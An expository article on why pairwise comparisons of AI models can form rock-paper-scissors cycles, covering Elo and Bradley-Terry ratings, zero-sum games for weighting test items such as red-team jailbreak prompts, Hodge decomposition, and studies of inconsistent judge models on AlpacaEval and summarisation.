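# Cycles in pairwise comparisons of AI models and the game-theoretic selection of test items

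## Scores, pairwise wins and two-player games

A pairwise comparison of AI models records which model in each pair does better on a shared set of tests. There may be no best model, because wins can form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors: model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Any ranking of these three puts one model above another that beats it. Using game theory, one can instead treat the table of results as a two-player game. Its solution gives a set of top models, along with weights that show which tests the result depends on. This approach works wherever several models take the same tests, whether the tests measure skill at video games or resistance to misuse. It matters a good deal in safety testing, where buyers and regulators may ask for the safest model even though there may not be one.

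### The score table

A test item is one prompt, task or attack on which every model can receive a score. A red-team suite is a set of test items designed to make a model produce harmful or unauthorised behaviour. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a current suite built from 264 prompts, 24 for each of eleven hazard categories such as violent crime and privacy. Eight models with openly available weights received the prompts both as written and in versions altered by known jailbreak techniques, which reword a request to get it past a model's safeguards. A group of judge models (language models used to decide whether an answer is harmful) then labelled every response as violating or not.

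The attack success rate is the share of responses evaluated by the judges that were violations under attack. The resistance score is one minus that rate, or the share of attempts that a model withstands. Across all eight models, Maple and colleagues found 11.08% unsafe responses to the plain prompts and 18.65% to the altered ones, so the overall resistance score was 81.35%.

A score table keeps the detail that this overall figure loses. Its rows are models, its columns are test items and its entries are scores. The evaluator has to choose how much each column covers. The MLCommons data could fill a table with one column per prompt or a much smaller one with a column per hazard. Every hazard has 24 prompts, so both tables give each model the same average as long as every prompt gets the same number of attempts. However, the number of columns on which one model beats another can differ between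 the two tables.

Entries in a column are comparable only if every model faced the same item with the same number of attempts and the same criterion for success. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) consider a prompt on which a single attempt succeeds one time in a hundred. An attacker who has 392 tries and needs only one success has about a 98% chance of succeeding. The same model on the same prompt therefore has a resistance score of 99% or 2%, depending on whether the attacker gets one try or 392. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison they re-examined, in which one attack method had that many samples per prompt and the other had one.

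Studies differ just as much in what they count as success. Some count any answer that isn't an explicit refusal, while others require that the answer serve the harmful purpose. For nine of their eleven hazards, Maple and colleagues count a response as violating if it endorses or normalises the harmful act, or gives help that someone could act on.

### Three ways to decide a win

A win relation records which model beats which in each pair, under a stated rule of comparison. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives a small score table that can be used to try out different rules. Here its entries stand for resistance scores in per cent.

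| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86 |
| Model B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Model C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84 |

The most familiar rule compares averages, and by this rule A beats B and B beats C. Another rule counts the items on which each model scores higher. A scores higher than both B and C on two items of three, and B scores higher than C on two of three, so the order is the same. But the two rules don't always agree. If C's score on item 2 rises from 74 to 84, its average becomes 87.3, the highest of the three, and the first rule ranks it first. C still loses to A on two items of three and to B on two of three, so the second rule still ranks it last.

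The two rules disagree because averaging uses the size of each difference and counting ignores it. Counting treats C's 23-point lead over A on item 3 the same as A's 9-point lead on item 2 in the altered table, as one item each. Ignoring size can be a defect, but it can also be a merit, because averaging makes sense only if a point means the same on every item. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) argue for counting on this ground in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*. Their example is an invented pentathlon of archery, basketball, cycling, synchronised swimming and tennis. Each sport has its own unit, so averaging the results would make no sense, but it is still clear who came ahead of whom. Resistance scores do share a unit, but an evaluator may not value ten points of resistance to requests about weapons the same as ten points on copyright.

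The remaining rule needs no score table. A person or a judge model reads two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the model with more picks wins the pair. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) says that modern leaderboards for language models are usually built from such votes. In red-teaming, if both models refuse an attack, they have resisted it equally, so a judge who must choose will choose on something else, perhaps tone. A judge model's preference can also depend on which answer it reads first. *Who can we trust?* (2026) explains that the probability that the judge prefers A's answer when A's comes first and the probability that it prefers B's answer when B's comes first should add up to one, but in practice they often don't. Anyone who uses a judge model therefore has to decide how to combine the results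 from the two orders before counting wins.

Cycles are also possible under only some of these rules. They can occur when each pair of models is compared by which model wins more items or by judges' preferences, but not when models are compared by average score, because numbers can always be put in order.

### From wins to a single rating

Leaderboards usually compress the wins into one number per model. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) recounts, Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry rediscovered in 1952. The Elo system used in chess rests on the same formula. Each model $i$ has a rating $r_i$, and the probability that $i$ beats $j$ is

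$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}.$$

A lead of 100 points thus predicts a win rate of 64%, and a lead of 400 points predicts odds of ten to one. Only the difference between ratings affects the prediction, so the starting level is arbitrary; *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) centres its scale on 1500 and treats a tie as half a win for each side. Chess federations update ratings game by game, adjusting each player's rating in proportion to the difference between the actual and predicted results. Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between two models' answers, instead finds the ratings that make all the votes most probable and then rescales them to look like Elo ratings, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains.

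All of this assumes that the odds of a win depend only on the difference between two ratings, which means that odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at two to one, and B beats C at two to one, then A must beat C at four to one, and no set of ratings can reproduce any other result. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that ratings can fit a table of win probabilities exactly only when the odds multiply this way for every three players. Rock-paper-scissors is the extreme case of failure. All three moves get the same rating, so the formula predicts an even contest between paper and rock, although paper always wins.

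A rating can mislead even without a cycle. In the pentathlon of Lanctot and colleagues, agent C beats both of its rivals in a majority of events and A beats only one, yet Elo gives A and C the same rating. This would happen if C beat both A and B by three events to two, while A beat B by four to one. A and C would then each have six wins in ten. When every pair meets equally often, the fitted ratings depend only on each player's total wins, so A and C would tie, some 147 points above B. The formula would predict that each of them beats B 70% of the time, although the true figures are 80% for A and 60% for C. It would also predict that A and C each win half of their events against each other, although C wins 60%.

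### Zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses, so one number is enough to describe each outcome. The payoff matrix lists these numbers, with a row for each choice of one player, a column for each choice of the other, and the row player's gain in each cell. For rock-paper-scissors it looks like this:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
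| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A row player who announces a single choice in advance loses one point, whichever choice it is. If the column player announces first, the row player gains one. In *Game Theory and Nash Equilibria*, Klein uses this gap between −1 and 1 to show that no pair of fixed choices can be stable.

A player can randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over their choices. Playing rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each gives an expected payoff of zero against anything the opponent does. Any other mixture does worse against an opponent who knows it. For example, someone who plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses an average of a quarter of a point per round to an opponent who always plays paper.

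If both players choose each of the three options with probability one third, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. A set of strategies with this property is an equilibrium. The lecture *Nash equilibrium and zero sum games* (2025) verifies the equilibrium of this game by checking each single choice in turn, which is enough because a mixture can never earn more than the best choice in it. The value of the game is the highest expected payoff that the row player can guarantee, here zero. The support of an equilibrium strategy is the set of choices to which it gives positive probability, here all three. Every choice in the support must be a best reply to the other player's strategy, since otherwise the player would gain by shifting probability away from it. All choices in the support therefore earn the same payoff. A choice outside the support usually earns less, although it may tie.

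John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has such a solution. His minimax theorem states that it makes no difference who has to reveal a strategy first, provided that both players may randomise. Write $A$ for the payoff matrix, and $x$ and $y$ for the mixed strategies of the row and column players. Then

$$\max_x \min_y \; x^{\mathsf T} A y \;=\; \min_y \max_x \; x^{\mathsf T} A y,$$

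and the common number is the value of the game. The value is always unique. The strategies that attain it need not be.

Finding them is routine. Daskalakis, in lecture notes on the theorem, presents a proof by linear programming, the technique of maximising a sum under constraints that are themselves sums, and credits it to George Dantzig in the 1940s. The proof doubles as a recipe. Look for the largest number $v$ for which some mixture of rows earns at least $v$ against every single column:

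$$\text{maximise } v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i A_{ij} \ge v \text{ for every } j, \qquad \sum_i x_i = 1, \qquad x_i \ge 0.$$

The companion problem for the column player has the same optimal value and gives that player's strategy. Shah notes in a University of Toronto course that the time needed grows only polynomially with the number of choices. For a table of eight models and 264 prompts, the program has nine unknowns (eight probabilities and $v$) and 264 inequalities, one for each column, which is very small for a linear program.

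### Two games on evaluation data

Evaluation results can define two different games. In the model-against-model game, both players choose a model, and the payoff measures how well the row player's model does against the column player's. Lanctot and colleagues use the margin, which is the number of items on which the row player's model does better minus the number on which it does worse. Balduzzi and colleagues use the logarithm of the odds of winning. Both players have the same options, so the value of the game is zero. An equilibrium strategy for the margin game is a maximal lottery, a distribution over models that no model or mixture of models beats in expectation. In the table of models A, B and C, A beats each of the others by two items to one, so both players choose A.

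In the models-against-items game, one player chooses a model and wants a high score, while the opponent chooses a test item and wants a low one. The score table is the payoff matrix. When the scores measure resistance to attacks, the opponent resembles an attacker looking for the most effective attack, and the value of the game is the highest expected resistance the model player can guarantee.

The same table now gives a different result. A model player who must name one model in advance should name B, which never scores below 85, while A can fall to 76 and C to 74. A mixture that chooses A with probability 20/33 and C with probability 13/33 does very slightly better, with an expected score of 85.06 on items 1 and 3 and 85.5 on item 2. The item player's best strategy puts probability 23/33 on item 1, 10/33 on item 3 and zero on item 2, and these probabilities are the item weights. Under these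 weights, A and C each score 85.06 and B scores 85. The value of the game is therefore 85.06, and the model player's support is A and C. B is excluded by 0.06 points, a margin too small for any real red-team measurement to resolve.

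## When pairwise wins can form a cycle and when they cannot

The smallest cycle takes three models and three items. The French mathematician Condorcet found the pattern in 1785 while studying elections, where each voter plays the part of a test item. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, give his example as three voters who each rank three candidates. Written as scores from 1 (worst) to 3 (best), it looks like this:

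| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Model B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Model C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

A beats B on items 1 and 3, B beats C on items 1 and 2, and C beats A on items 2 and 3. Each win is by two items to one, yet all three models have the same average. The cycle can persist when the averages differ. If A's score on item 1 rises from 3 to 9, its average becomes 4, twice that of the others, but C still beats it on items 2 and 3.

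A Condorcet winner is a model that beats every other model in pairwise comparison, and this table has none. A cycle further down a table matters less. Elkind and colleagues give an example with six voters in which two candidates tie with each other and both beat the remaining three, which form a cycle. Anyone who only wants to know which models are at the top can ignore such a cycle.

Searching for cycles is easy if every pair has met. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) proves that it is enough to check every group of three. To see why, suppose that no pair ties and that A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C instead, then A, C and D do. The same argument shortens any longer cycle until only three models are left. Eight models make 56 groups of three, and one needn't even go through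 them one by one to count the cycles. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, quote a formula by Kendall and Smith that uses only each model's record. If model $i$ beats $w_i$ of the other models and loses to $l_i$ of them, the number of three-model cycles among $n$ models is

$$\frac{n(n^2-1)}{24} - \frac{1}{8}\sum_i (w_i - l_i)^2.$$

For eight models this comes to 20 at most.

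### Why pass/fail items rule cycles out

Suppose that every model takes the same items and that each result is a pass (1) or a fail (0). Write $s_{Ak}$ for A's result on item $k$. A wins the item if it passes and B fails, in which case $s_{Ak} - s_{Bk} = 1$. It loses the item if it fails and B passes, and the difference is $-1$. If both pass or both fail, nobody wins and the difference is 0. So the difference records the outcome on every item, and adding up over items gives

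$$\text{A's wins over B} - \text{A's losses to B} = \sum_k (s_{Ak} - s_{Bk}) = T_A - T_B,$$

where $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the numbers of items that A and B pass. A beats B exactly when $T_A$ is larger than $T_B$. A cycle would need $T_A > T_B > T_C > T_A$, which is impossible.

The result comes from voting theory. *Approval voting and Arrow's impossibility theorem* (Maniquet and Mongin, 2014) credits it to Inada in 1964 and states it for voters who sort candidates into two classes, such as satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Majority voting between pairs then ranks the candidates by how many voters approve of each.

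If a red-teaming suite tries each prompt once and labels each response safe or unsafe, counting wins adds no information beyond the average score. The model with the highest resistance score is the Condorcet winner, unless two models tie for first place, and the model-against-model game picks it.

Grouping prompts can make cycles possible again. In the MLCommons suite, a table with one pass/fail column per prompt can't contain a cycle. But if an evaluator computes a resistance score for each of the eleven hazards and gives each hazard to the model with the higher score, the entries are graded rather than pass/fail, and three hazards can reproduce Condorcet's table. The evaluator faces the same choice when attacks are repeated. Suppose A withstands an attack with probability $a$ and B with probability $b$. If the evaluator matches one random attempt on A with one on B, A alone resists with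 probability $a(1-b)$ and B alone with probability $b(1-a)$. The difference is $a - b$, so the margins still add up to a difference of totals and no cycle can occur. A cycle can occur if the evaluator instead compares $a$ with $b$ and counts the whole item for the model with the higher probability.

A pass mark turns graded scores into passes and fails, but the choice of mark can decide the winner. In the earlier table of resistance scores, a pass mark of 80 puts B first, because only B passes all three items. A pass mark of 86 puts A first because of its scores of 89 and 93, and a pass mark of 95 puts C first because of its 99.

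The best known of the other patterns that exclude cycles is single-peakedness, which Elkind and colleagues trace to Duncan Black in 1948. Scores are single-peaked if the models can be placed on a line, say from most to least cautious, so that each item favours some point on the line and scores fall off on either side of it. Of any three models, the middle one is then never the worst on any item, whereas in Condorcet's table each model is the worst once. If no two models tie on an item, a cycle always requires three items that put three of the models in Condorcet's pattern, so an evaluator who finds a cycle can examine those items.

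Inada proved in 1969 that his list of such conditions was complete. *Conditions for Social Preference Transitivity When Cycle Involved and A Ô-Î Framework* (2022) reproduces the list, which begins with two-level preferences. Two-level scoring is the only condition that an evaluator can easily impose by design. Whether the scores are single-peaked, for example, depends on the models.

### What makes a cycle possible

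Cycles can arise when graded scores are counted as wins. In *Close and Sort*, Liu, Chen and Yan (2026) counted wins from the grades that judge models gave to answers, comparing seven systems at a time on five questions. About 35% of 3,600 such comparisons contained a cycle, although with so few questions many of these could be due to chance.

A judge that picks the better of two answers can create a cycle even on a single prompt. Jiang and colleagues point out that one person who uses several criteria can have cyclic preferences. Suppose a judge prefers whichever answer is better on at least two of accuracy, clarity and tone. If three answers have the scores in Condorcet's table, with the three criteria in place of the items, the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. This can be avoided by asking the judge to label each answer on its own as harmful or not, because each answer then keeps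 the same label whichever answer it is compared with.

In a direct contest, a player may have no result that is independent of its opponent. How well a Go program plays depends on its opponent, and Balduzzi and colleagues report a cycle among three Go programs. The same could happen if language models attacked and defended against one another, since an attack that works on one model may fail on another.

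The remaining source of cycles is comparing different pairs of models on different items. This can produce a cycle even with pass/fail items or average scores, because both guarantees require every pair to be compared on the same items. Suppose an evaluator tests A and B on item 1, where A passes and B fails, B and C on item 2, where B passes and C fails, and C and A on item 3, where C passes and A fails. Each model has passed one item and failed one, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Such patchy data is common. Jiang and colleagues developed their method partly for film ratings, where 99% of the possible entries were missing, so the people who had rated films 1 and 2 were mostly not those who had rated films 2 and 3.

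### Curl and the Hodge decomposition

A list of cycles says nothing about how strong they are. For that one needs the win rates. Write $p_{AB}$ for the rate at which A beats B, with ties as half a win, and take the logarithm of the odds:

$$\ell_{AB} = \ln \frac{p_{AB}}{1 - p_{AB}}.$$

This is positive if A beats B, negative if it loses and zero if they are even, and $\ell_{BA} = -\ell_{AB}$. The curl of three models is the sum around the loop,

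$$\text{curl}(A,B,C) = \ell_{AB} + \ell_{BC} + \ell_{CA}.$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply along a chain, so their logarithms add. If each $\ell_{ij}$ equals a difference of ratings $r_i - r_j$, every rating appears once with a plus and once with a minus in the sum, so the curl is zero. The converse also holds if every pair has met. If every curl is zero, we can choose any model C as the zero point and set $r_i = \ell_{iC}$, which gives $\ell_{ij} = \ell_{iC} - \ell_{jC} = r_i - r_j$ for all pairs. So a Bradley-Terry rating fits the table if and only if the curl of every group of three is zero.

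Real tables never fit exactly, if only because win rates come from limited samples. The Hodge decomposition, which Jiang and colleagues brought into ranking from geometry, splits the table into a part that ratings can explain and a part that they can't. If every pair has met, the recipe that Balduzzi and colleagues give is short. Each model's rating is the average of its row of log-odds, including a zero for the model against itself:

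$$r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \ell_{ij}, \qquad \ell_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + c_{ij}.$$

The differences $r_i - r_j$ make up the transitive part, and the remainders $c_{ij}$ make up the cyclic part. Each $c_{ij}$ is the sum of the curls of all triples that contain $i$ and $j$, divided by $n$. The ratings $r_i$ are the least-squares fit to the log-odds. The two parts are orthogonal, so their squared norms add up to the squared norm of the whole table, and the cyclic part can be measured as a share of that total.

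If model A beats model B 70% of the time, B beats model C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time, the curl is the sum of the log-odds, 0.847 + 0.405 + 0.405, or about 1.66. A's rating is (0.847 − 0.405)/3 = 0.147, B's is −0.147 and C's is 0.

| Pair | Win rate | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.7 | 0.847 | 0.295 | 0.553 |
| B over C | 0.6 | 0.405 | −0.147 | 0.553 |
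| C over A | 0.6 | 0.405 | −0.147 | 0.553 |

The squared log-odds add up to 1.047, and the cyclic part accounts for 0.917 of that, or about 88%. The ratings put A first because its win over B is the largest of the three, although C beats A. They also put C above B, although B beats C. Any ranking of a three-model cycle gets at least one pair wrong, but this one (A, C, B) gets two wrong, while A, B, C would get only one wrong. Fitting Bradley-Terry ratings by maximum likelihood instead of averaging log-odds shrinks the ratings slightly, to 0.134 and −0.134, but doesn't change the order.

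Jiang and colleagues recommend publishing the size of the unexplained part along with any ranking, as a "certificate of reliability". In this example, it would show that the ranking is very unreliable. In a longer table, they would also check where the cycles occur. If the cyclic part comes from groups of three models with similar ratings, the order of the models ranked 27th, 28th and 29th means little, but the 4th may still be clearly better than the 60th.

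If some pairs have never been compared, checking groups of three is no longer enough to rule out cycles. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, and nobody has compared A with C or B with D. The table contains a cycle of four but no complete group of three, so there is no curl to compute. To handle this, Jiang and colleagues split the unexplained part further into a local component, which appears in groups of three, and a "harmonic" component, which appears only around longer loops.

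### A poor fit without a cycle

A nonzero curl does not mean that there is a cycle. Suppose that A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C 60% of the time. The models are then clearly ordered A, B, C. But the curl is 2.197 + 2.197 − 0.405, or about 3.99, more than twice that of the real cycle above. With zero curl, the two odds of 9 to 1 would multiply to give A odds of 81 to 1 against C, but the actual odds are 3 to 2. In the Hodge decomposition, the cyclic part makes up 54% of the squared size.

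The name "cyclic part" is therefore misleading. Three models form a cycle only if the three log-odds around the loop are all positive or all negative. The cyclic share equals the square of their sum divided by three times the sum of their squares, so it is above one third when there is a cycle and at most two thirds when there is none. The first table, at 88%, must therefore contain a cycle, but a share of 54% is possible with or without one, and one has to look at who beat whom.

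Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) distinguish transitive games from additive ones in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*. A game is transitive if, whenever $i$ beats $j$ and $j$ beats $k$, $i$ also beats $k$. It is additive if the log-odds of $i$ beating $k$ equal the log-odds of $i$ beating $j$ plus those of $j$ beating $k$. Every additive game is transitive, but the 90/90/60 example is transitive without being additive.

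The ratings in that example put the players in the right order, but this isn't guaranteed. Bertrand and colleagues consider a player 1 who beats both opponents with probability $\gamma$, and a player 2 who beats player 3 with probability $\delta$. If every pair meets equally often, the ratings again depend on total expected wins, which are $2\gamma$ for player 1 and $1 - \gamma + \delta$ for player 2. Player 2 therefore gets the higher rating whenever $\gamma$ is below $(1+\delta)/3$. With $\gamma$ at 0.55 and $\delta$ at 0.95, player 1 is favored against both opponents but has only 1.10 expected wins to player 2's 1.40. The pentathlon of Lanctot and colleagues, with $\gamma$ at 0.6 and $\delta$ at 0.8, lies exactly on the boundary. For safety testing this is arguably worse than a cycle, because a single best model exists and the rating fails to put it first.

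Their remedy is to give each player two numbers, a strength $u_i$ and a positive consistency $v_i$, and to predict

$$\ell_{ij} = v_i v_j (u_i - u_j).$$

The stronger player always has a better than even chance of winning, so these predictions can't form a cycle. A player with high consistency beats weaker opponents more reliably and loses to stronger ones more reliably. The 90/90/60 example fits exactly with strengths of 1, 0 and −1 for A, B and C, and consistencies of 0.45, 4.88 and 0.45. B's high consistency makes the results against it predictable, while those between A and C are close to even.

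Bertrand and colleagues let the consistencies take either sign when they fit real results, so the fit can also reveal cyclic play. They used 4.7 million online chess games and 1.7 million tournament games of StarCraft II, a strategy game that experts consider partly cyclic. When they kept only pairs of chess players with more than 80 games between them, all the consistencies were positive, so the main component was fully transitive. StarCraft II looked less transitive than chess even among pairs with more than 200 games. Chess also looked less transitive when pairs had fewer games, so some of the apparent cyclic play was probably noise.

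Pass/fail suites are usually transitive without being additive in log-odds. Suppose A passes 90 of 100 items, B passes 50 and C passes 10. With ties counted as half a win, A beats B at a rate of 0.7, B beats C at 0.7 and A beats C at 0.9. The margins of 40 items and 40 items add up to 80, but the log-odds don't add up, since 0.847 + 0.847 is less than 2.197. The curl is therefore about −0.5, and the decomposition labels roughly 1% of the table cyclic. Jiang and colleagues list the average score difference, the difference between the shares of wins and losses, and the log-odds as alternative inputs to the same decomposition. On complete pass/fail data, either of the first two gives a curl of exactly zero.

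## Cycles found in evaluations of AI systems

The cycle among three Go programs mentioned above can't be the fault of a judge, because the rules of Go decide who wins. Balduzzi and colleagues took published results for seven versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and for a rival program called Zen. One version of AlphaGo used a value network, which estimates who is winning, and another used a policy network, which proposes moves. The value version usually beat the policy version, the policy version always beat Zen, and Zen usually beat the value version. Two rating systems made these predictions:

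| Pair | Actual win rate | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version over policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version over Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen over value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

The Elo ratings give the wrong favourite in two of the three pairs. They rank the policy version first, the value version second and Zen third, matching the order of their expected wins against each other (1.3, 1.1 and 0.6). The policy version comes first because it always beats Zen, although it usually loses to the value version. Swapping the top two would leave only one pair wrong.

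Multidimensional Elo gives each program $i$ a rating $r_i$ and two further numbers, $c_{i1}$ and $c_{i2}$. It predicts the log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ as

$$\ell_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + (c_{i1}c_{j2} - c_{i2}c_{j1}).$$

Each program's two extra numbers can be read as a point on a plane. If three programs have equal ratings and their points lie at the same distance from the centre, 120 degrees apart, the second bracket has the same positive value for each neighbouring pair, taken in order around the circle, so the formula predicts a cycle. A better fit is expected when each program gets two extra numbers and there are only 28 pairs to fit, so the improvement doesn't show that the system would predict new games well.

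The weakest result in the cycle is Zen's 60% score against the value version. The two programs would have to play about 100 games for 60% to be two standard errors above an even score.

### A judge's contradictions on AlpacaEval

When a judge model picks the winners, a cycle can arise because the judge's choices among three fixed answers to a single prompt are inconsistent. A cycle can also arise when the judge is consistent on every prompt but the models are good at different prompts, as in Condorcet's table, in which case it reflects the models' strengths.

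Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for both on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions that range from information searches to coding. Its leaderboard compares every model with one baseline, GPT-4-Turbo, and ranks the models by how strongly a judge prefers their answers to the baseline's. Xu and colleagues instead compared all pairs of 20 models, with GPT-4-Turbo as the main judge and GPT-3.5-Turbo as a second judge for some comparisons. For each pair of answers, they asked the judge for the probability that the first model's answer was better, twice in each order of presentation, and averaged the four results. They counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

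Their first measure is the share of instructions on which the judge's three preferences contradict one another. This includes cycles, but also contradictions that involve ties, such as rating A level with B and B level with C while preferring A to C. Dropping the tie band leaves almost only true cycles. The results for four groups of three models, in per cent of instructions, were:

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
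|---|---|---|---|---|
| A far ahead of B, B far ahead of C | 3.98 | 0.25 | 21.37 | 1.12 |
| A far ahead of B, B close to C | 5.96 | 1.24 | 22.48 | 0.25 |
| A close to B, B far ahead of C | 3.98 | 0.99 | 22.86 | 1.86 |
| All three close | 8.45 | 2.86 | 20.87 | 1.99 |

Most of the contradictions therefore involve ties. Two of the eight possible outcomes for three pairs are cycles, so a judge that flipped coins would produce a cycle on 25% of instructions. Both judges did far better than chance. GPT-4-Turbo's judgments contradicted each other most often when the three models were close.

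The second measure needs no threshold. It uses the judge's probabilities for two pairs to predict the probability for the third with the Bradley-Terry formula, then measures how far the prediction is from the actual probability. It does this for each pair in turn and averages the results. The measure is zero exactly when the curl is zero. It was between 0.11 and 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo and about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

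GPT-3.5-Turbo produced few cycles, but on more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order of the answers reversed its preference in at least one pair. Averaging over both orders then gave many results near 0.5, which count as ties. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as a preference for long answers, decided the remaining comparisons. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would never produce a cycle, so a low cycle rate can't show that a judge is accurate.

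### Position bias or reasoning?

In the group where all three models were close, GPT-4-Turbo kept all three preferences on 217 instructions when the order of the answers was swapped. Only one of these instructions had a contradiction, compared with 67 of the other 588. This suggests that position bias is the main cause of contradictions, although answers of about equal quality may cause the judge's preferences both to vary with the order and to contradict each other.

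A comparison of two procedures provides better evidence. Showing the answers in both orders and averaging, instead of picking one order at random, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions by 17% to 44%, depending on the group of models. The reduction was smallest when all three models were close.

Xu and colleagues attribute the rest to the judge's reasoning, which may apply different criteria to different pairs. One contradiction in 217 instructions is weak evidence for this, but their test of other prompts adds a little support. When they asked the judge to reason step by step before choosing, the number of instructions with stable preferences rose from 217 to 301, but contradictions also rose, from 68 to 153. So reducing position bias doesn't always reduce contradictions. Giving the judge a checklist of criteria without asking for reasoning had almost no effect, with 64 contradictions instead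 of 68.

Both judges are models from 2023. When ties counted, the weaker judge gave contradictory verdicts more often than the stronger one, so current judges may well be more consistent, but two judges are too few to establish a trend.

### What happens to whole models

A judge's preferences can be contradictory on single instructions without producing a cycle between models. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, they found no cycles in any of the 1,140 groups of three that can be formed from 20 models. When they repeated the analysis with one judgment per comparison, in a random order, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, Yi-34B-Chat beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat. The models' answers were the same in both analyses, and this cycle appeared only with the less careful judging, so the judging better explains it than the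 models' strengths do.

The choice of baseline can change a ranking even if there is no cycle. In the earlier example, A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C only 60% of the time, so A is the best model. But if C is the baseline, B scores 90% and A scores 60%, so B ranks first. Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 models as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. On average, 61% of the models had the same position in any two of the rankings.

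Their remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other, followed by a Bradley-Terry fit. This removes the dependence on a single baseline, although the ratings still depend on which models take part. They compared the resulting order with Chatbot Arena's, which comes from human votes. Kendall's correlation, which depends on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order, rose from 63.2% to 68.4%, and from 82.1% to 86.3% after a correction for the judge's preference for long answers. The second gain means that 13 of the 190 pairs of models were ordered differently from Chatbot Arena, down from 17. The length correction had a much larger effect, cutting the number from 35 to 17 for the original AlpacaEval ranking. So perfectly consistent bias, which produces no cycles, may have distorted this leaderboard more than the use of a single baseline did.

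In a full tournament, a model that joins 19 others needs 19 sets of comparisons instead of one. To reduce this number, Xu and colleagues propose matching each new model first against a random opponent and then against the models with the closest ratings. This takes about five sets of comparisons for a leaderboard of this size, and the resulting rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena nearly as well as those from a full tournament.

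### Counting cyclic triples in other judges

Averages over many prompts can hide how unevenly a judge's contradictions are spread. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judge models compare summaries of 30 documents, each by the same eight summarisation systems. Eight summaries make 56 groups of three per document. For coherence, one of their four criteria, they found:

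| Judge | Cyclic triples overall | Documents with at least one cycle | Cyclic triples in the worst document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 33.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.4% | 46.7% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 50.0% | 30.4% |

Across all four criteria, the share of documents with a cycle ranged from 33% to 67%. Gupta and Kumar regard this as widespread inconsistency that the low overall rates conceal. However, much of it follows from the number of triples in each document. If each of the 56 triples had an independent 0.8% chance of being cyclic, about 36% of documents would contain a cycle, close to the 33% for Llama. Triples share pairs, so they aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a low rate of cyclic triples can produce a high share of documents with a cycle.

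Mistral's result is harder to explain this way. If 4.1% of triples were cyclic and the cycles were independent, about 90% of documents would contain at least one. Only 50% did, so Mistral's cycles were concentrated in fewer documents. In the worst document, 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic. Deciding each comparison by coin flip would give 14 on average, and the maximum for eight competitors is 20. Mistral had by far the most cycles and was also the least accurate judge in this small sample. Its ranking of the eight systems had almost no correlation with the human ranking (0.07, against 0.57 to 0.71 for the other judges).

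All these cycles concern fixed summaries of one document, so they come from how the judges compare summaries. They don't show that the summarisation systems would form a cycle over all 30 documents.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, used judges for a different purpose, ranking households by their need for housing and emergency patients by urgency. Their measure, Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency, is

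$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{\text{number of cyclic triples}}{\text{largest possible number}}.$$

It equals 1 if there are no cycles and 0 if there are as many as possible. Mistral's worst document would score 0.15.

The three models tested as judges had seven or eight billion parameters. Llama was the most consistent by this measure on all four datasets. Qwen was the least consistent on three of them, but its final rankings changed the least between runs on all four. Getting the same ranking from repeated runs therefore does not prove that the underlying comparisons were free of cycles.

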